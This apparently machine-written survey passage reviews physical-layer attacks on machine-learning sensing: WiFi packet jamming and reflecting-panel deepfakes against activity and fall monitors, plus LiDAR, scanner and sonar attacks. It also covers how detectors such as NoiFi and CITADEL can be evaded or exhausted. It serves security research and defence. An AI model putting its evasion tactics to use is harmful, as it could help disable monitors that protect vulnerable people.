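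An attack that imitates a whole measurement should carry over between applications more easily, because it does not exploit a weakness in any particular classifier. Kortz and colleagues tested this on breathing monitors that use the channel reports WiFi devices send one another. They recorded a person breathing ten times a minute and reproduced the recording with the panel. Three published methods for estimating breathing rate gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute from the reproduction, although the researchers had not designed the attack for any of them. A loss mask lacks this advantage, because the data that remains after a gap does not match a genuine recording of the wrong activity.

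### How attackers search on other sensors

Researchers who attack cameras, LiDAR and radar mostly use methods other than search without gradients, which suggests that it is not a general tool for attacking sensors.

The closest example on a different sensor is probably the Poltergeist attack of 2021, which uses sound to disturb the motion sensors that help a camera stabilise its picture. The camera then corrects for movements that never happened and blurs the image, which can mislead an object detector. The attack reportedly uses Bayesian optimisation, a derivative-free method, to find harmful kinds of blur. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then chooses the next trial using the model's predicted scores for untried candidates and the uncertainty of those predictions. It suits problems with a few continuous settings, where each trial takes a lot of time or computation.

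Poltergeist supports the broad claim that attackers can search without gradients on more than one sensor. It provides little evidence about the genetic algorithm, because it uses a different method on a different problem. Its attack also blurs the image rather than removing it, since light still reaches the camera.

The LiDAR study by You and colleagues comes much closer to the WiFi problem, because choosing which slices to remove is the same kind of task as choosing which packets to remove. There are about ten billion ways to choose 10 slices out of 50, and a genetic algorithm could search these directly. You and colleagues instead ranked the slices with Integrated Gradients, which needs a detector whose gradients the attacker can compute. They describe their attacker as having no access to the detector's internals, so the gradients have to come from the attacker's own copy of the detector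 or from a stand-in.

Ranking the slices by importance seems to help. Hiding every car from PointPillars took 30 slices when the most important were chosen first, and all 50 slices in the target region when they were chosen at random. But random selection is a weak baseline here. The target region was 1.5 times as large as the car's bounding box, so perhaps a third of the slices contained no car, and 30 well-chosen slices would cover most of the car.

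A fairer comparison is with an attacker who aims at the middle of the object. On nuScenes, displacing the points in 20 chosen slices hid 96.6% of cars, compared with 78.3% for 20 central slices. On KITTI, three chosen slices hid 97.0% of pedestrians, compared with 74.3% for three central ones. The advantage remained in simulations with the lower removal rates that Sato and colleagues had measured from a moving car. At 50 km/h, three chosen slices hid 92.7% of pedestrians, and three central ones hid 67.4%.

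Researchers have also used gradients to attack the scanners that look for objects under people's clothing. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, studied systems that send short radio waves from many positions and compute an image from the echoes. Their simulated attacker adds a signal at each position. If w stands for the strengths and phases of these signals, the attacker looks for the w that minimises

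‖image(w) − wanted image‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures how far the scanner's image is from the attacker's target, which may be blank or show a different object. The second term penalizes strong signals, with weight λ. The software computes the image in smooth mathematical steps, so the attacker can work out how a small change in each signal would affect every pixel.

Dorje and colleagues tried search without gradients on five classical imaging methods and five that use machine learning. They compared images with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. When the attacker wanted a blank image, the classical methods' images scored 0.85 against the blank and 0.13 against the true image, while the machine-learning methods' images scored 0.57 and 0.18. With a tight limit on the attack's strength, the machine-learning methods' images stayed closer to the true image, scoring 0.59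 against it and 0.17 against the blank. Three of the five machine-learning methods worked only on simulated data, so the two groups aren't fully comparable.

Random signals also wiped out the true image, but they had to be much stronger and could not produce a chosen object. The WiFi results are similar. Random interference is often enough to stop a sensor from working, and the attacker needs a search mainly to get a particular result or to use less interference.

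The scanner study provides limited evidence about sensing classifiers. It measures image similarity but doesn't test whether a person or a program would still notice a weapon. It combines recorded signals in simulation because the researchers' hardware could not keep the attacker and scanner synchronised. Its attacker also adds signals, whereas a WiFi jammer removes measurements.

Even attackers who change physical objects often use a model first to search for changes that work. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View*, describe MetaWave, which attacks radar using small tags that absorb or reflect its waves. Its designers optimised the tags in a simulated copy of the scene, which traced the paths of radio waves, before using them. The choice of search method therefore depends partly on what kind of model the attacker can build.

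### Gradients from the physics

An attacker with a physical model of how a signal travels may be able to compute gradients through that model. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) does this for underwater sound. In the paper's simulation, a submarine passes a microphone connected to a neural network, and a second source plays a sound designed to make the network miss the submarine. The attacker can choose 6,000 values, one for each time step in a one-second signal.

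The adjoint method, a standard technique, calculates the gradient from two simulations. The first runs forwards from the sources to the microphone, and the second runs backwards from the microphone to calculate how much each earlier sound contributed to the network's output. The more obvious method, changing each value slightly and simulating the sound again, would take 11 hours for each step of the search, because it needs 6,000 simulations of about 6.7 seconds each.

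Bassett and colleagues found a way to avoid repeating even these two. They write the simulation as a large set of linear equations,

A·u = B·f + C·g

where u is the sound pressure everywhere in the water at every moment (about 71 million numbers), f is the attacker's signal and g is the submarine's. The matrix A describes how sound spreads, while B and C place the two sources in the water. The microphone hears only a small part of u, which a further matrix D selects:

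s = Dᵀ·u = Dᵀ·A⁻¹·(B·f + C·g)

The term Dᵀ·A⁻¹ does not depend on the attacker's signal, so it is computed once as Yᵀ and reused for every candidate, giving s = Yᵀ·(B·f + C·g). Computing it takes about as long as one ordinary simulation, because a sound played one step later arrives one step later.

Suppose, for example, that a click from the attacker reaches the microphone at strength 0.5 after two steps and 0.2 after three. The attacker's contribution to the reading at step 10 is then 0.5·f₈ + 0.2·f₇. If the network's error grows by 4 for each extra unit of pressure at step 10, raising f₈ by one unit increases the error by 2 through that reading, and raising f₇ by one unit increases it by 0.8. The click at step 8 also affects the reading at step 11, so the full gradient adds up all such contributions, which takes only arithmetic and no new simulation.

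Computing a gradient took about 13 seconds with the standard adjoint method and 0.11 to 0.15 seconds with the new approach, which was 87 to 118 times faster. Three networks that had correctly classified at least 95.9% of clean test signals misclassified almost all of them under attack.

These results come from an easy case for the attacker. The submarine's sound was a pure tone, everything took place in simulation, and the attacker knew the network completely. Bassett and colleagues also designed a separate signal for each recording, including its background noise, which a real attacker could not know in advance. They leave signals that work with any noise to future research. Their method therefore solves the problem of computing gradients but not the problem of new recordings, which the WiFi masks partly solved.

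The method also requires the microphone to stay in one place, since Y describes how sound reaches that spot. It would not help with jamming that stops a WiFi transmitter, where there is no useful gradient to compute.

### Gradients from a learned model

An attacker rarely has equations that describe an indoor space accurately enough to predict the WiFi channel, so Kortz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it for any setting of their reflecting panel. The panel has 256 elements, each with two states, so it has about 10⁷⁷ possible settings.

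Like a loss mask, a panel setting is a string of zeros and ones, so a digit cannot change by a small amount. To use gradients anyway, the program gives each element an adjustable number. It rounds these numbers to zeros and ones before each prediction but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. This is not mathematically exact, but it often works. The program then flips single elements and pairs of elements, keeping any change that brings the predicted channel closer to the target. This last step, a search without gradients, improved the result only slightly. Two-state choices alone therefore don't rule out using gradients.

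Trained from scratch, the learned model needed about 30,000 measurements to become as accurate as the noise in the equipment allowed. When the researchers moved the receiving antennas a little and started from a model they had already trained, fewer than 1,000 new measurements were enough. Larger changes required more, but still fewer than training from scratch.

The attacker who achieved the 58.0% success rate used no gradients, choosing the best match for each moment from a fixed family of panel patterns. The learned model and gradient search produced the 34.0% from the copy in another room. The simpler method isn't necessarily better, because its attacker had an antenna in the victim's room, and knowing the channel probably mattered more than how sophisticated the search was.

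Neither result shows that the panel could hide a real event. Kortz and colleagues describe the channel at the victim's receiver as

H = H_static + H_event + H_panel

where the terms stand for the room, any real movement and the panel's reflections. They assume that nothing moves during the attack, so H_event is zero and the panel only has to add a convincing imitation. To hide a fall, the panel would have to produce the exact opposite of H_event at every moment, for a fall that the attacker has never seen. A person's movement would also change the room that the model had learned. The attack is therefore a threat to a burglar alarm that someone wants to set off, or to a monitor that someone wants to fool about an empty room, but it's much weaker evidence about missed falls.

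### Which method suits which attack

The table compares the searches and how much better each did than chance.

| Attack | What the attacker chooses | How they search | Comparison with random choices | Tested physically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi jamming, Liu and colleagues | Which packets to remove | Genetic algorithm | Better than random gaps on all four systems | Yes |
| LiDAR removal, You and colleagues | Which slices to change | Ranking by gradients | 30 slices to hide every car, against 50 | No |
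| Body scanner, Dorje and colleagues | A signal at each scanning position | Gradients through the imaging software | Random signals could blank an image but not choose one | Partly, with recorded signals |
| Underwater sound, Bassett and colleagues | 6,000 sound values | Gradients through the wave equation | None | No |
| WiFi deepfake from another room, Kortz and colleagues | 256 two-state elements at each moment | Gradients through a learned model, then single changes | 34.0%, against 20.7% in shuffled order | Yes |
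| WiFi deepfake from the same room, Kortz and colleagues | One pattern from a fixed family at each moment | Best match | 58.0%, against 19.3% in shuffled order | Yes |

Gradients work better when the attacker adds a signal whose effect changes smoothly, and the attacker has thousands of values to set and can write down or learn how the signal travels. With that many values, trying candidates blindly would usually take far too long.

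Search without gradients makes more sense than gradient-based search when a measurement either arrives or doesn't, or when the classifier is something like a random forest. It is also simpler to set up, but it only works if the attacker can run many trials quickly, as with stored recordings and a surrogate model.

Many attacks need neither method. The roadside LiDAR attacks hid pedestrians without searching for a pattern, and random gaps reduced the accuracy of three of the four WiFi systems to about chance. Defenders who consider only sophisticated searches will overlook the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

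### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies runs the same search on several sensors, or several searches on one sensor with the same number of trials. They also differ widely in how much computing they used. In the run they plotted, Liu and colleagues tried at most 350 masks, though they scored each one on several recordings and at several delays. Kortz and colleagues ran up to 32,000 predictions for every moment of a fabricated event, on top of the real measurements they needed to train the model. If one attack succeeds more often than another, the reason could be the search method, the sensor or the amount of computing.

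The WiFi experiments also lack a basic control. Liu and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random gaps, but a fair baseline would be the best of 350 random masks, as scored on the surrogate. If one random mask in a hundred worked well, this would find at least one 97% of the time, and the algorithm's copying and splicing would be largely pointless. If only one in 10,000 did, it would succeed about 3% of the time, and the genetic algorithm would be justified. Nobody has published the share of random masks that work well, which would settle the question.

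A better experiment could start with recordings from WiFi, LiDAR and radar and describe every attack as a mask, a string of zeros and ones in which each zero removes a packet, a slice of the view or a short stretch of radar data. On each sensor, the researchers would remove the same share of the data and compare four methods: one random mask, the best of many random masks, a genetic algorithm, and a ranking by gradients. Every method except the single random mask would get the same number of queries, meaning candidate masks run through the classifier. The researchers would need to count physical measurements separately, because querying a surrogate takes almost no effort and measuring in someone's home may be impossible.

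They would then test the winning masks on people, rooms and types of classifier not used in the search, and record how often each mask produced the chosen label and how often it produced any wrong label. For LiDAR, this would also test whether removing points can make a classifier label a pedestrian as a cyclist, which the published removal attacks did not attempt. Repeating each search with different random starting points would also matter, because the success rate of random gaps against WiLSTM varied by 19 percentage points from one series of tests to the next.

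## Can a monitor tell an attack from ordinary signal loss?

A monitor that recognised jamming could at least warn someone not to trust its labels, but WiFi recordings have gaps even without an attack. Liu and colleagues found gaps in more than half of their normal recordings, and they point out that the gaps a moving body causes differ from one behaviour to another. Such gaps are partly evidence of what the person is doing, so a monitor can neither treat every gap as an attack nor safely ignore them all.

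### How much goes missing without an attacker

*Finding the Missing Data* (2024) measured ordinary signal loss in a cluttered conference room while eight volunteers made gestures, with a home router and a cheap receiver only 1.5 metres apart. On average, 14.51% of the data was missing, and the loss in individual seconds ranged from 1% to 70%. The random jamming attack probably removes about 31% of a recording. A monitor on this network that raised an alarm only when loss exceeded 70% would miss the attack, and one with a much lower limit would mistake seconds of high ordinary loss for attacks.

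Measurements are even less regular on networks that also carry everyday traffic. According to *Resource-Efficient Wi-Fi CSI-Based Sensing via Exploiting the Age of Samples* (2026), these networks rarely provide frequent measurements at regular intervals. At low packet rates, the measurements miss peaks and troughs in the signal, and random timing makes this worse (*Practical Wi-Fi-based Motion Recognition Under Variable Traffic Patterns*, 2026).

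*FuseFi* (2025), a system that senses from ordinary traffic, describes gaps with two numbers. The missing rate is the share of short, equal time slots that contain no packet. The sampling coefficient of variation measures irregularity:

SCV = (standard deviation of the time between packets) / (average time between packets)

At 100 packets per second, losing every second packet gives a missing rate of 50% and an SCV of 0, because the remaining packets are evenly spaced. Losing the same number in one half-second gap gives an SCV of about 3.5. The random jamming attack works out to a missing rate of about 31% and an SCV of roughly 1. The *FuseFi* tests included recordings artificially thinned to missing rates of up to 90% and SCVs of up to 3. These are test settings, not typical values, but they suggest that jamming would stand out less in a system that relies on everyday traffic than in one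 that sends its own packets at a fixed rate, as Liu and colleagues' systems did.

### A detector that looks only at gaps

Liu and colleagues built a detector that uses the number of gaps and their longest, shortest, average and median lengths, rather than the CSI values. They trained it only on normal recordings, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The detector is an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that cut the data at random places. Unusual recordings tend to end up on their own after fewer cuts. For example, suppose the forest uses only the longest gap, and five normal recordings have longest gaps of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 70 milliseconds. A tree makes its first cut at a random point between 10 and 70. The cut has a three-in-four chance of landing between 25 and 70, which separates the 70-millisecond recording from the rest. In that case, a new recording with a 75-millisecond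 gap is grouped with only that recording after one cut. A new recording with an 18-millisecond gap always needs at least two cuts, because it has close neighbours on both sides. The forest averages the number of cuts over many trees and flags recordings with a low average.

The detector caught every recording jammed with a network card and 98.8% of those jammed with a software radio, but it also flagged 23% of normal recordings.

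Most of these false alarms presumably came from recordings with gaps, since recordings without gaps should rarely look suspicious. If all of them did, and half of the normal recordings had gaps, the detector flagged 46% of the recordings with ordinary gaps. It may therefore have learned something closer to detecting noticeable gaps than detecting jamming.

Changing the detector's threshold would change both the share of attacks it catches and the share of normal recordings it flags. Liu and colleagues report only one threshold, so it is unclear how many attacks the detector would catch if it flagged, for example, 1% of normal recordings. They describe the 23% false-alarm rate as sacrificing "a little usability", which seems to understate the problem for a monitor that runs all day.

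### The false alarms in a day

A monitor that checks consecutive, non-overlapping two-second windows checks 43,200 of them a day. At a false-alarm rate of 23%, it raises about 9,900 false alarms a day, or about one every nine seconds.

The next table shows the effect of lower rates. It assumes that an attacker jams one window in 10,000, about four a day, and that the detector catches every jammed window.

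| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 9,936 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1% | 432 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 1 in 2 |

If one window in 10,000 contained an attack, even a detector that is right about 99.9% of normal windows would produce about ten false alarms for each genuine one. The rate of attacks on home monitors is unknown but probably far lower, which would mean even more false alarms for each genuine one.

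A monitor could wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm. At the 23% false-alarm rate, three in a row would occur 1.2% of the time if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't, because a busy network tends to stay busy for minutes. Waiting also works best against an attacker who jams continuously. An attacker who jams only when a person moves may affect a single window, and in a fall monitor that window could contain the fall.

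### Were the jammed recordings really indistinguishable?

Liu and colleagues' detector, which uses gap statistics, flagged jammed recordings at least 75 percentage points more often than normal ones. It would have flagged both equally often if the two had the same gap statistics. This result contradicts the researchers' argument that limiting jamming to eight gaps per second, each under 80 milliseconds, makes jammed recordings hard to tell from normal ones.

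The likely reason is that the two limits apply separately. Three invented recordings show how an attack can pass both checks and still look odd:

| Recording | Gaps per second | Longest gap | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy channel | 7 | 20 ms | At most 14% |
| Body blocks the signal | 1 | 70 ms | At most 7% |
| Random jamming | 8 | 75 ms | About 31% |

Each value in the last row is acceptable alone, but neither ordinary cause produces both so many gaps and such long ones. The random attack does so nearly every time. It jams the signal 16 times in a two-second recording, for random durations between 0 and 80 milliseconds, and the longest of these averages 80 × 16/17, or about 75 milliseconds. The targeted attack searches within the same limits, and its score does not favour masks that look ordinary.

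This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Liu and colleagues did not publish how often each combination of number and length occurred in normal recordings. A detector strict enough to flag nearly a quarter of normal recordings will also catch attacks that are only slightly unusual.

### What an attacker would lose by imitating ordinary gaps

An attacker could try to match the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of statistics occurs naturally, but this would probably remove most of the untargeted attack's effect. The four rebuilt systems classified at least 97% of normal recordings correctly. If half of those recordings had gaps, and gaps caused every mistake, the systems misclassified at most about 6% of the recordings with gaps. An attack that reproduced ordinary gaps at ordinary moments should do about as little damage, whereas random jamming reduced accuracy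 by 53 to 87 percentage points in the worst rooms. The estimate is rough because the share of recordings with gaps comes from a separate set, but the difference is very large.

The targeted attack might keep more of its success, because none of the five statistics measures when a gap occurs. In the ten-reading example in the first section, one gap hid the fall if it covered the impact but had no effect if it came earlier. But an attacker who must keep gaps few or short has far fewer masks to choose from. The original limits allow more than 10²⁷ masks for a 200-packet recording, whereas a single seven-packet gap can go in only 194 places, and perhaps none of these produces the label the attacker wants.

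Nobody has measured this loss. One way would be to repeat the search with a penalty for looking unusual,

score(m) = F(m) − w · A(m)

where F(m) is the original score of mask m, A(m) is the detector's anomaly score and w sets how much the attacker cares about detection. Plotting the success rate against the detection rate for several values of w would show whether the attack survives. A defender could respond by adding the timing of gaps to the statistics, although bodies also block packets mainly while people move, so gaps during a movement are not suspicious in themselves.

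### Shuffling the noise

*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NoiFi, a detector tested on attacks that alter CSI values. An adversarial change works only if its values are in the right places, so shuffling them destroys its effect on the classifier. Random noise is still random noise after shuffling, and NoiFi uses this difference to tell the two apart.

NoiFi treats a recording as a clean signal plus noise, x = s + δ. A neural network trained to remove noise estimates s, and subtracting the estimate from x leaves an estimate of δ. NoiFi shuffles this noise five times, then uses most of the victim's own classifier to convert the original noise and each shuffled version into 512 features. The anomaly score is the average distance between them:

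α = (1/5) · Σₙ ‖τ − τₙ‖

Here τ is the list of features for the original noise, and τₙ is the list for the n-th shuffled version. A high score suggests that the arrangement of the noise affected the classifier, which is a sign of an attack.

Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi against four standard attacks on two WiFi datasets, one of people and one of a robot arm. Its AUROC (called AUC in an earlier section) was between 0.93 and 1.00.

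A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set to keep false alarms below 1%, NoiFi detected only 45% of the changes made by the simplest attack on the human activity data, despite an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of that attack, but it still fooled the classifiers in 72% to 80% of cases. NoiFi detected at least 84% of the other attacks on the same data. The tests used 100 adversarial changes per attack and apparently about as many harmless ones, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Those rates correspond to 432 and 43 false alarms a day in the earlier table.

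The main tests also favoured NoiFi because Shahriar and colleagues made the harmless noise by shuffling the adversarial changes. The detector uses the same operation, so shuffling the noise again could hardly make a difference. They also tested other kinds of noise separately against one of the attacks. The AUROC was 0.986 for isolated spikes and 0.979 for short bursts, so the method does not depend entirely on the noise being shuffled adversarial changes.

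Shahriar and colleagues then let the attacker minimise the anomaly score as well as fool the classifier. The more weight the attacker gave to stealth, the less often the attack succeeded, and NoiFi still detected the attacks well. This is encouraging for detecting additive attacks, though all the tests altered stored data instead of transmitting signals. They left out gradient-free attacks because these need too many queries to run in real time. That reason does not apply to jamming masks, which an attacker prepares in advance.

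Shahriar and colleagues cite the jamming attack among the threats to WiFi sensing, but they did not test missing data. Deletion breaks the assumption that the recording is a clean signal plus noise. In the first section's example, the readings around the impact of the fall were 2, 8, 9, 7, 2. If jamming removes the middle three and the software interpolates, the recording becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. A noise-removing network would probably treat this flat line as a clean signal. The estimated noise would then be close to 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which shuffling cannot change, so the anomaly score would be low. If the software leaves zeros in the gap, the estimated noise is large, but it depends on how well the network estimates the missing signal. In both cases, the score no longer measures what NoiFi's designers intended.

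### Detecting the jamming itself

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) looks for the traces that jamming leaves in channel state information. The team designed the system for factories, where wireless sensors report on machinery, and trained and tested it on real jamming in a laboratory.

CITADEL runs a tiny neural network on each sensor that checks every window of 32 packets and forwards suspicious ones to a larger computer. A classifier on that computer labels each forwarded window as normal or as one of three known kinds of jamming: constant, sweeping across frequencies, or pulsed. Three further tests look for jamming that fits none of these categories. The first measures the classifier's uncertainty, and the second measures how far the window's features lie from those of familiar windows. The third rebuilds the window with a model trained only on familiar data, then checks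 whether the classifier's label changes. CITADEL averages the three scores and flags the window if the average is too high or if the third test alone gives an extreme result.

The first stage flagged 8.6% of normal windows, mostly because people were moving. The second stage cleared about 95% of these, which left a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. CITADEL detected all jamming of the three known kinds. It was also tested on 15 kinds that were not in its training data, with new timing patterns or signal shapes, and flagged an average of 97.1% of those windows as unfamiliar. It assigned most of the rest to a known kind of jamming, which still raises an alarm. Its worst result was on one type of short burst, where it raised no alarm for 5% of windows.

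Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt several earlier detectors and ran them on the same data. The comparison includes these three:

| Detector | Known jamming caught | New jamming caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| JamShield | 99.1% | 44.8% | 0.1% |
| HussainEdge | 99.9% | 55.9% | 5.8% |
| JADE | 64.0% | 82.8% | 13.2% |

Two of the earlier detectors caught nearly all of the known jamming but only about half of the new kinds, so a high detection rate on known attacks does not reliably predict the rate on new ones.

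A false-alarm rate of 0.4% is far better than 23%, but the number of false alarms also depends on how often the system checks. CITADEL's sensors record about four packets per second. If the system checks a new, overlapping window after each packet, as its timing suggests, it makes about 345,600 checks per sensor each day, and about 1,400 of them produce false alarms. Many of these would come in clusters, because neighbouring windows share most of their packets. If the windows didn't overlap, each sensor would produce about 43 false alarms a day.

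Movement is also more common in a home than in these tests, where it made up 23% of the normal data. If all of the final false alarms came from movement, the false alarm rate while someone was moving would be about 1.7%. Bouferroum and colleagues add that the thresholds are site-specific, so each new building would need its own calibration.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested attempts to evade CITADEL only in software, by altering recordings of real jamming. With moderate changes, the strongest method they tried evaded the system 4.2% of the time on average. With the largest changes, it got 57.9% of sweeping attacks past the first stage. They do not consider this a security breach, because the second stage catches nearly all such windows once it receives them, and they expect any attack strong enough to harm the link to disturb the CSI. But a window that the first stage lets through never reaches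 the second, so the complete system misses it.

CITADEL would probably also miss the packet-blocking attack on WiFi sensing. Its design assumes that any jammer that disrupts a link adds energy that appears in the CSI. Liu and colleagues' jammer transmits while the victim's transmitter is waiting, so the interference distorts no packets, and those sent afterwards measure a clean channel. CITADEL's input lists the strength and phase of 32 successive packets without their arrival times, so it also omits the gaps between packets. Bouferroum and colleagues acknowledge that bursts under 100 milliseconds may go undetected, and the WiFi attack uses bursts of at most 80 milliseconds.

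The gap detector uses only the timing of packets and CITADEL uses only their contents, so they cover different attacks. No one appears to have tested a combination of the two, though it seems an obvious step. The combined system would have the false alarms of both.

### A detected gap is still a gap

Even a perfect jamming detector would not show whether someone had fallen during the jamming. Suppose a fall produces the readings 2, 8, 9, 7, 2 and a harmless movement produces 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. If jamming removes the middle three readings, both recordings become 2, gap, 2. A program that receives only those readings must give the same answer in both cases. It can guess from what usually happens, as software that fills in lost data has to, but it cannot check the guess against the recording.

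Detection lets the monitor report that it has no reliable data for those two seconds, instead of reporting "no fall". This helps only if someone acts on the warning, and with thousands of warnings a day, nobody will. Bouferroum and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of alerts when an attacker sets off false ones. That keeps staff from being overwhelmed, but an attacker could use up the limit and then jam the signal without triggering another alert.

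### When the false measurement is plausible

Jamming leaves gaps in a recording, but other attacks leave the network working normally. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* lists several that change the CSI over the air without breaking the connection. A low rate of packet loss therefore does not prove that a recording is genuine.

An attack is hardest to detect when its false recording exactly matches a real one. A monitor that uses only the measurement must treat the two recordings the same way, so it can flag the false one only by also flagging the real one. More generally, if an attacker's recordings have the same distribution as ordinary ones, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, regardless of its algorithm or training data.

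In an experiment with CITADEL that comes close to this case, Bouferroum and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the connection between the two stages and replaces incoming data with old, genuine recordings. The second stage missed 93.7% of these replays, and the 6.3% it caught may be little more than its usual false alarms on windows of that kind. Random changes to the data evaded it at most 13.5% of the time, so the replays succeeded because they were realistic.

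One recommended defense is to attach a unique code to each window of sensor data so that the computer can reject old data. The code provides evidence from outside the measurement, and it works against someone who tampers with the network. It doesn't protect against interference in the room, because the sensor would attach a valid code to a false measurement. Physical deepfakes interfere in this way by using a reflecting panel to imitate a person's movement, although the published ones are still far from perfect copies.

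Independent evidence about the radio channel could help a monitor identify jamming. A transmitter can record when it had to wait for a busy channel, which would distinguish packets it never sent from packets that a body blocked on the way. *Detecting MAC Layer Collision Abnormalities in CSMA/CA Wireless Networks* (Lopez Toledo and Wang, 2008) proposed a related check for attacks on network service. The method observes the successful transmissions and collisions of devices on a network and assesses how well the observed traffic explains the collisions. A sensing system could similarly check whether any known device had something to send when the channel was busy during a gap in its data.

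Detecting interference would not always show whether it was an attack. *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, an early study by Xu, Trappe and colleagues, describes attackers whose signals break the network's rules for sharing a channel. Liu and colleagues' attacker, however, sends standard WiFi signals, which could look like a neighbour's video call. Evidence of a fall has to come from a sensor that the same interference cannot disrupt. A second WiFi receiver on the same channel would lose the same two seconds of signal, but a pressure mat or a motion sensor worn by the person could still detect the fall.

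## Can a classifier be made to work when data is missing?

A monitor that cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary signal loss could still work if its classifier recognised events from the remaining data. Some researchers train classifiers to handle missing data, and others try to recover it. Both approaches need some evidence of the event to survive the attack, and the attacks in the earlier sections often leave very little.

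### Training for the worst deletion

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) treats missing data as a game between two players. One player chooses the classifier's weights. The other then deletes K features from each example by setting them to zero, picking the features whose removal does the most harm.

Their classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the label from the sign of the total. Let y be +1 for a fall and −1 for anything else. Ordinary training penalises an example x by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), which is zero only if the total has the right sign with some room to spare. The robust version uses the loss after the worst deletion:

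L(w, x, y) = max over α of max(0, 1 − y · w·(x ∘ (1 − α)))

Here α is a string of zeros and ones that marks the K deleted features with ones, and ∘ multiplies feature by feature. Training looks for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ L(w, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The first term discourages large weights, and C sets how much the losses count against it.

With a linear classifier, a computer can find the worst deletion without trying every one, which would be impossible with hundreds of features. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the correct decision, so the worst deletion always removes the K largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis used this to turn the game into a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that can be solved efficiently.

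For example, suppose a fall produces the four features 3, 1, 1, 1 and a quiet room produces four zeros. The table shows the weights from ordinary training and from robust training with K = 1. C is large, so neither classifier may misclassify these two examples. The weights are rescaled to whole numbers, which does not affect the decisions.

| Training | Weights | Threshold for a fall | Total, nothing missing | Total, worst feature missing | Total, worst two missing |
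|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Robust | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Ordinary training gives the strongest feature the most weight, so 9 of the 12 points come from one feature, and the classifier misses the fall if that feature is lost. Robust training makes every feature contribute 3 points, so the classifier still detects the fall after losing any one feature, and in this case any two. However, it is also more sensitive to weak evidence. If the last feature alone reads 2 in an otherwise quiet room, the robust classifier gets a total of 6 and reports a fall, while the ordinary one gets 2 and does not.

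Globerson and Roweis tested the method on 12 pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training images of each digit. As they deleted more pixels from each test image, up to 150 of 784, the robust classifier's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary classifier's. Deleting the 50 pixels that the imaginary opponent would choose made an eight look like a five and a nine look like a seven. Deletion alone can therefore push an image toward a particular wrong label, at least when the attacker can pick individual pixels.

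The test was easier for the defender than an attack would be. The missing pixels were chosen at random, and Globerson and Roweis chose K using images missing as many pixels as the test images. A defender against jamming doesn't know in advance how much data will be lost. On one collection of emails, the robust spam filter lost its advantage once about 20 of the 185 features were missing, and both filters then did no better than always guessing the more common class. A later paper, *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, offers two other training methods for the same problem and proves limits on their expected error.

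This theory fits WiFi sensing poorly because a jammer deletes packets, not features. A feature such as the average speed of a movement depends on many packets, so one gap can slightly change every feature without deleting any.

### Letting partial views vote

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit, known or unknown, can change the label of a new recording. Robust training gives no such guarantee. One way to get a certificate is to classify many random subsets of the data and take a vote.

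The fall from the first section, with readings 1, 2, 1, 2, 8, 9, 7, 2, 1, 1, shows how this works. Suppose a detector looks at every group of five readings and votes "fall" if any reading in the group is above 5. Of the 252 possible groups, 231 include at least one of the three strong readings, so "fall" wins by 231 votes to 21. If an attacker deletes the 8 and the 9, only 56 groups are left. The 7 appears in 35 of them, so "fall" still wins, by 35 to 21. If the attacker deletes all three strong readings, the detector votes "no fall" on all 21 remaining groups.

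The general rule follows from counting the lost votes. An attacker who deletes r of n readings destroys every group of k that contained one of them, and the share of groups left is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. At worst, every destroyed group had voted for the correct label. If that label had a share p₁ of the original votes and the runner-up had p₂, the correct label is certain to win when

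p₁ − (1 − q) > p₂.

In the example, two deletions leave 0.917 − 0.778 = 0.139, which is more than 0.083, but three leave nothing. The vote therefore protects detection of the fall against two deletions but not against mask B, which removed exactly the three strong readings. It also makes the detector oversensitive, since a single stray reading above 5 in a quiet room would split the vote evenly.

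Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, used this kind of vote to protect images against an attacker who can change pixels as well as hide them. Changed pixels can add votes for a wrong label, so they used the stricter condition that p₁ − (1 − q) must exceed one half. On handwritten digits, they kept 45 random pixels out of 784 in each view. The vote was right about 97% of the time, and for more than half of the images, no change to 8 or fewer pixels could alter the label. With these settings, even a unanimous vote could not guarantee the label against changes to more than 11 pixels. Keeping fewer pixels makes each changed pixel less likely to appear in a view, but with only 5 pixels per view, accuracy dropped to about 32%.

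The classifier's input also had to show which pixels were missing. A zero would have meant black, so each brightness s was stored as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0), which no real brightness produces. WiFi software that fills gaps with zeros or linear interpolation doesn't preserve this distinction between missing and measured values.

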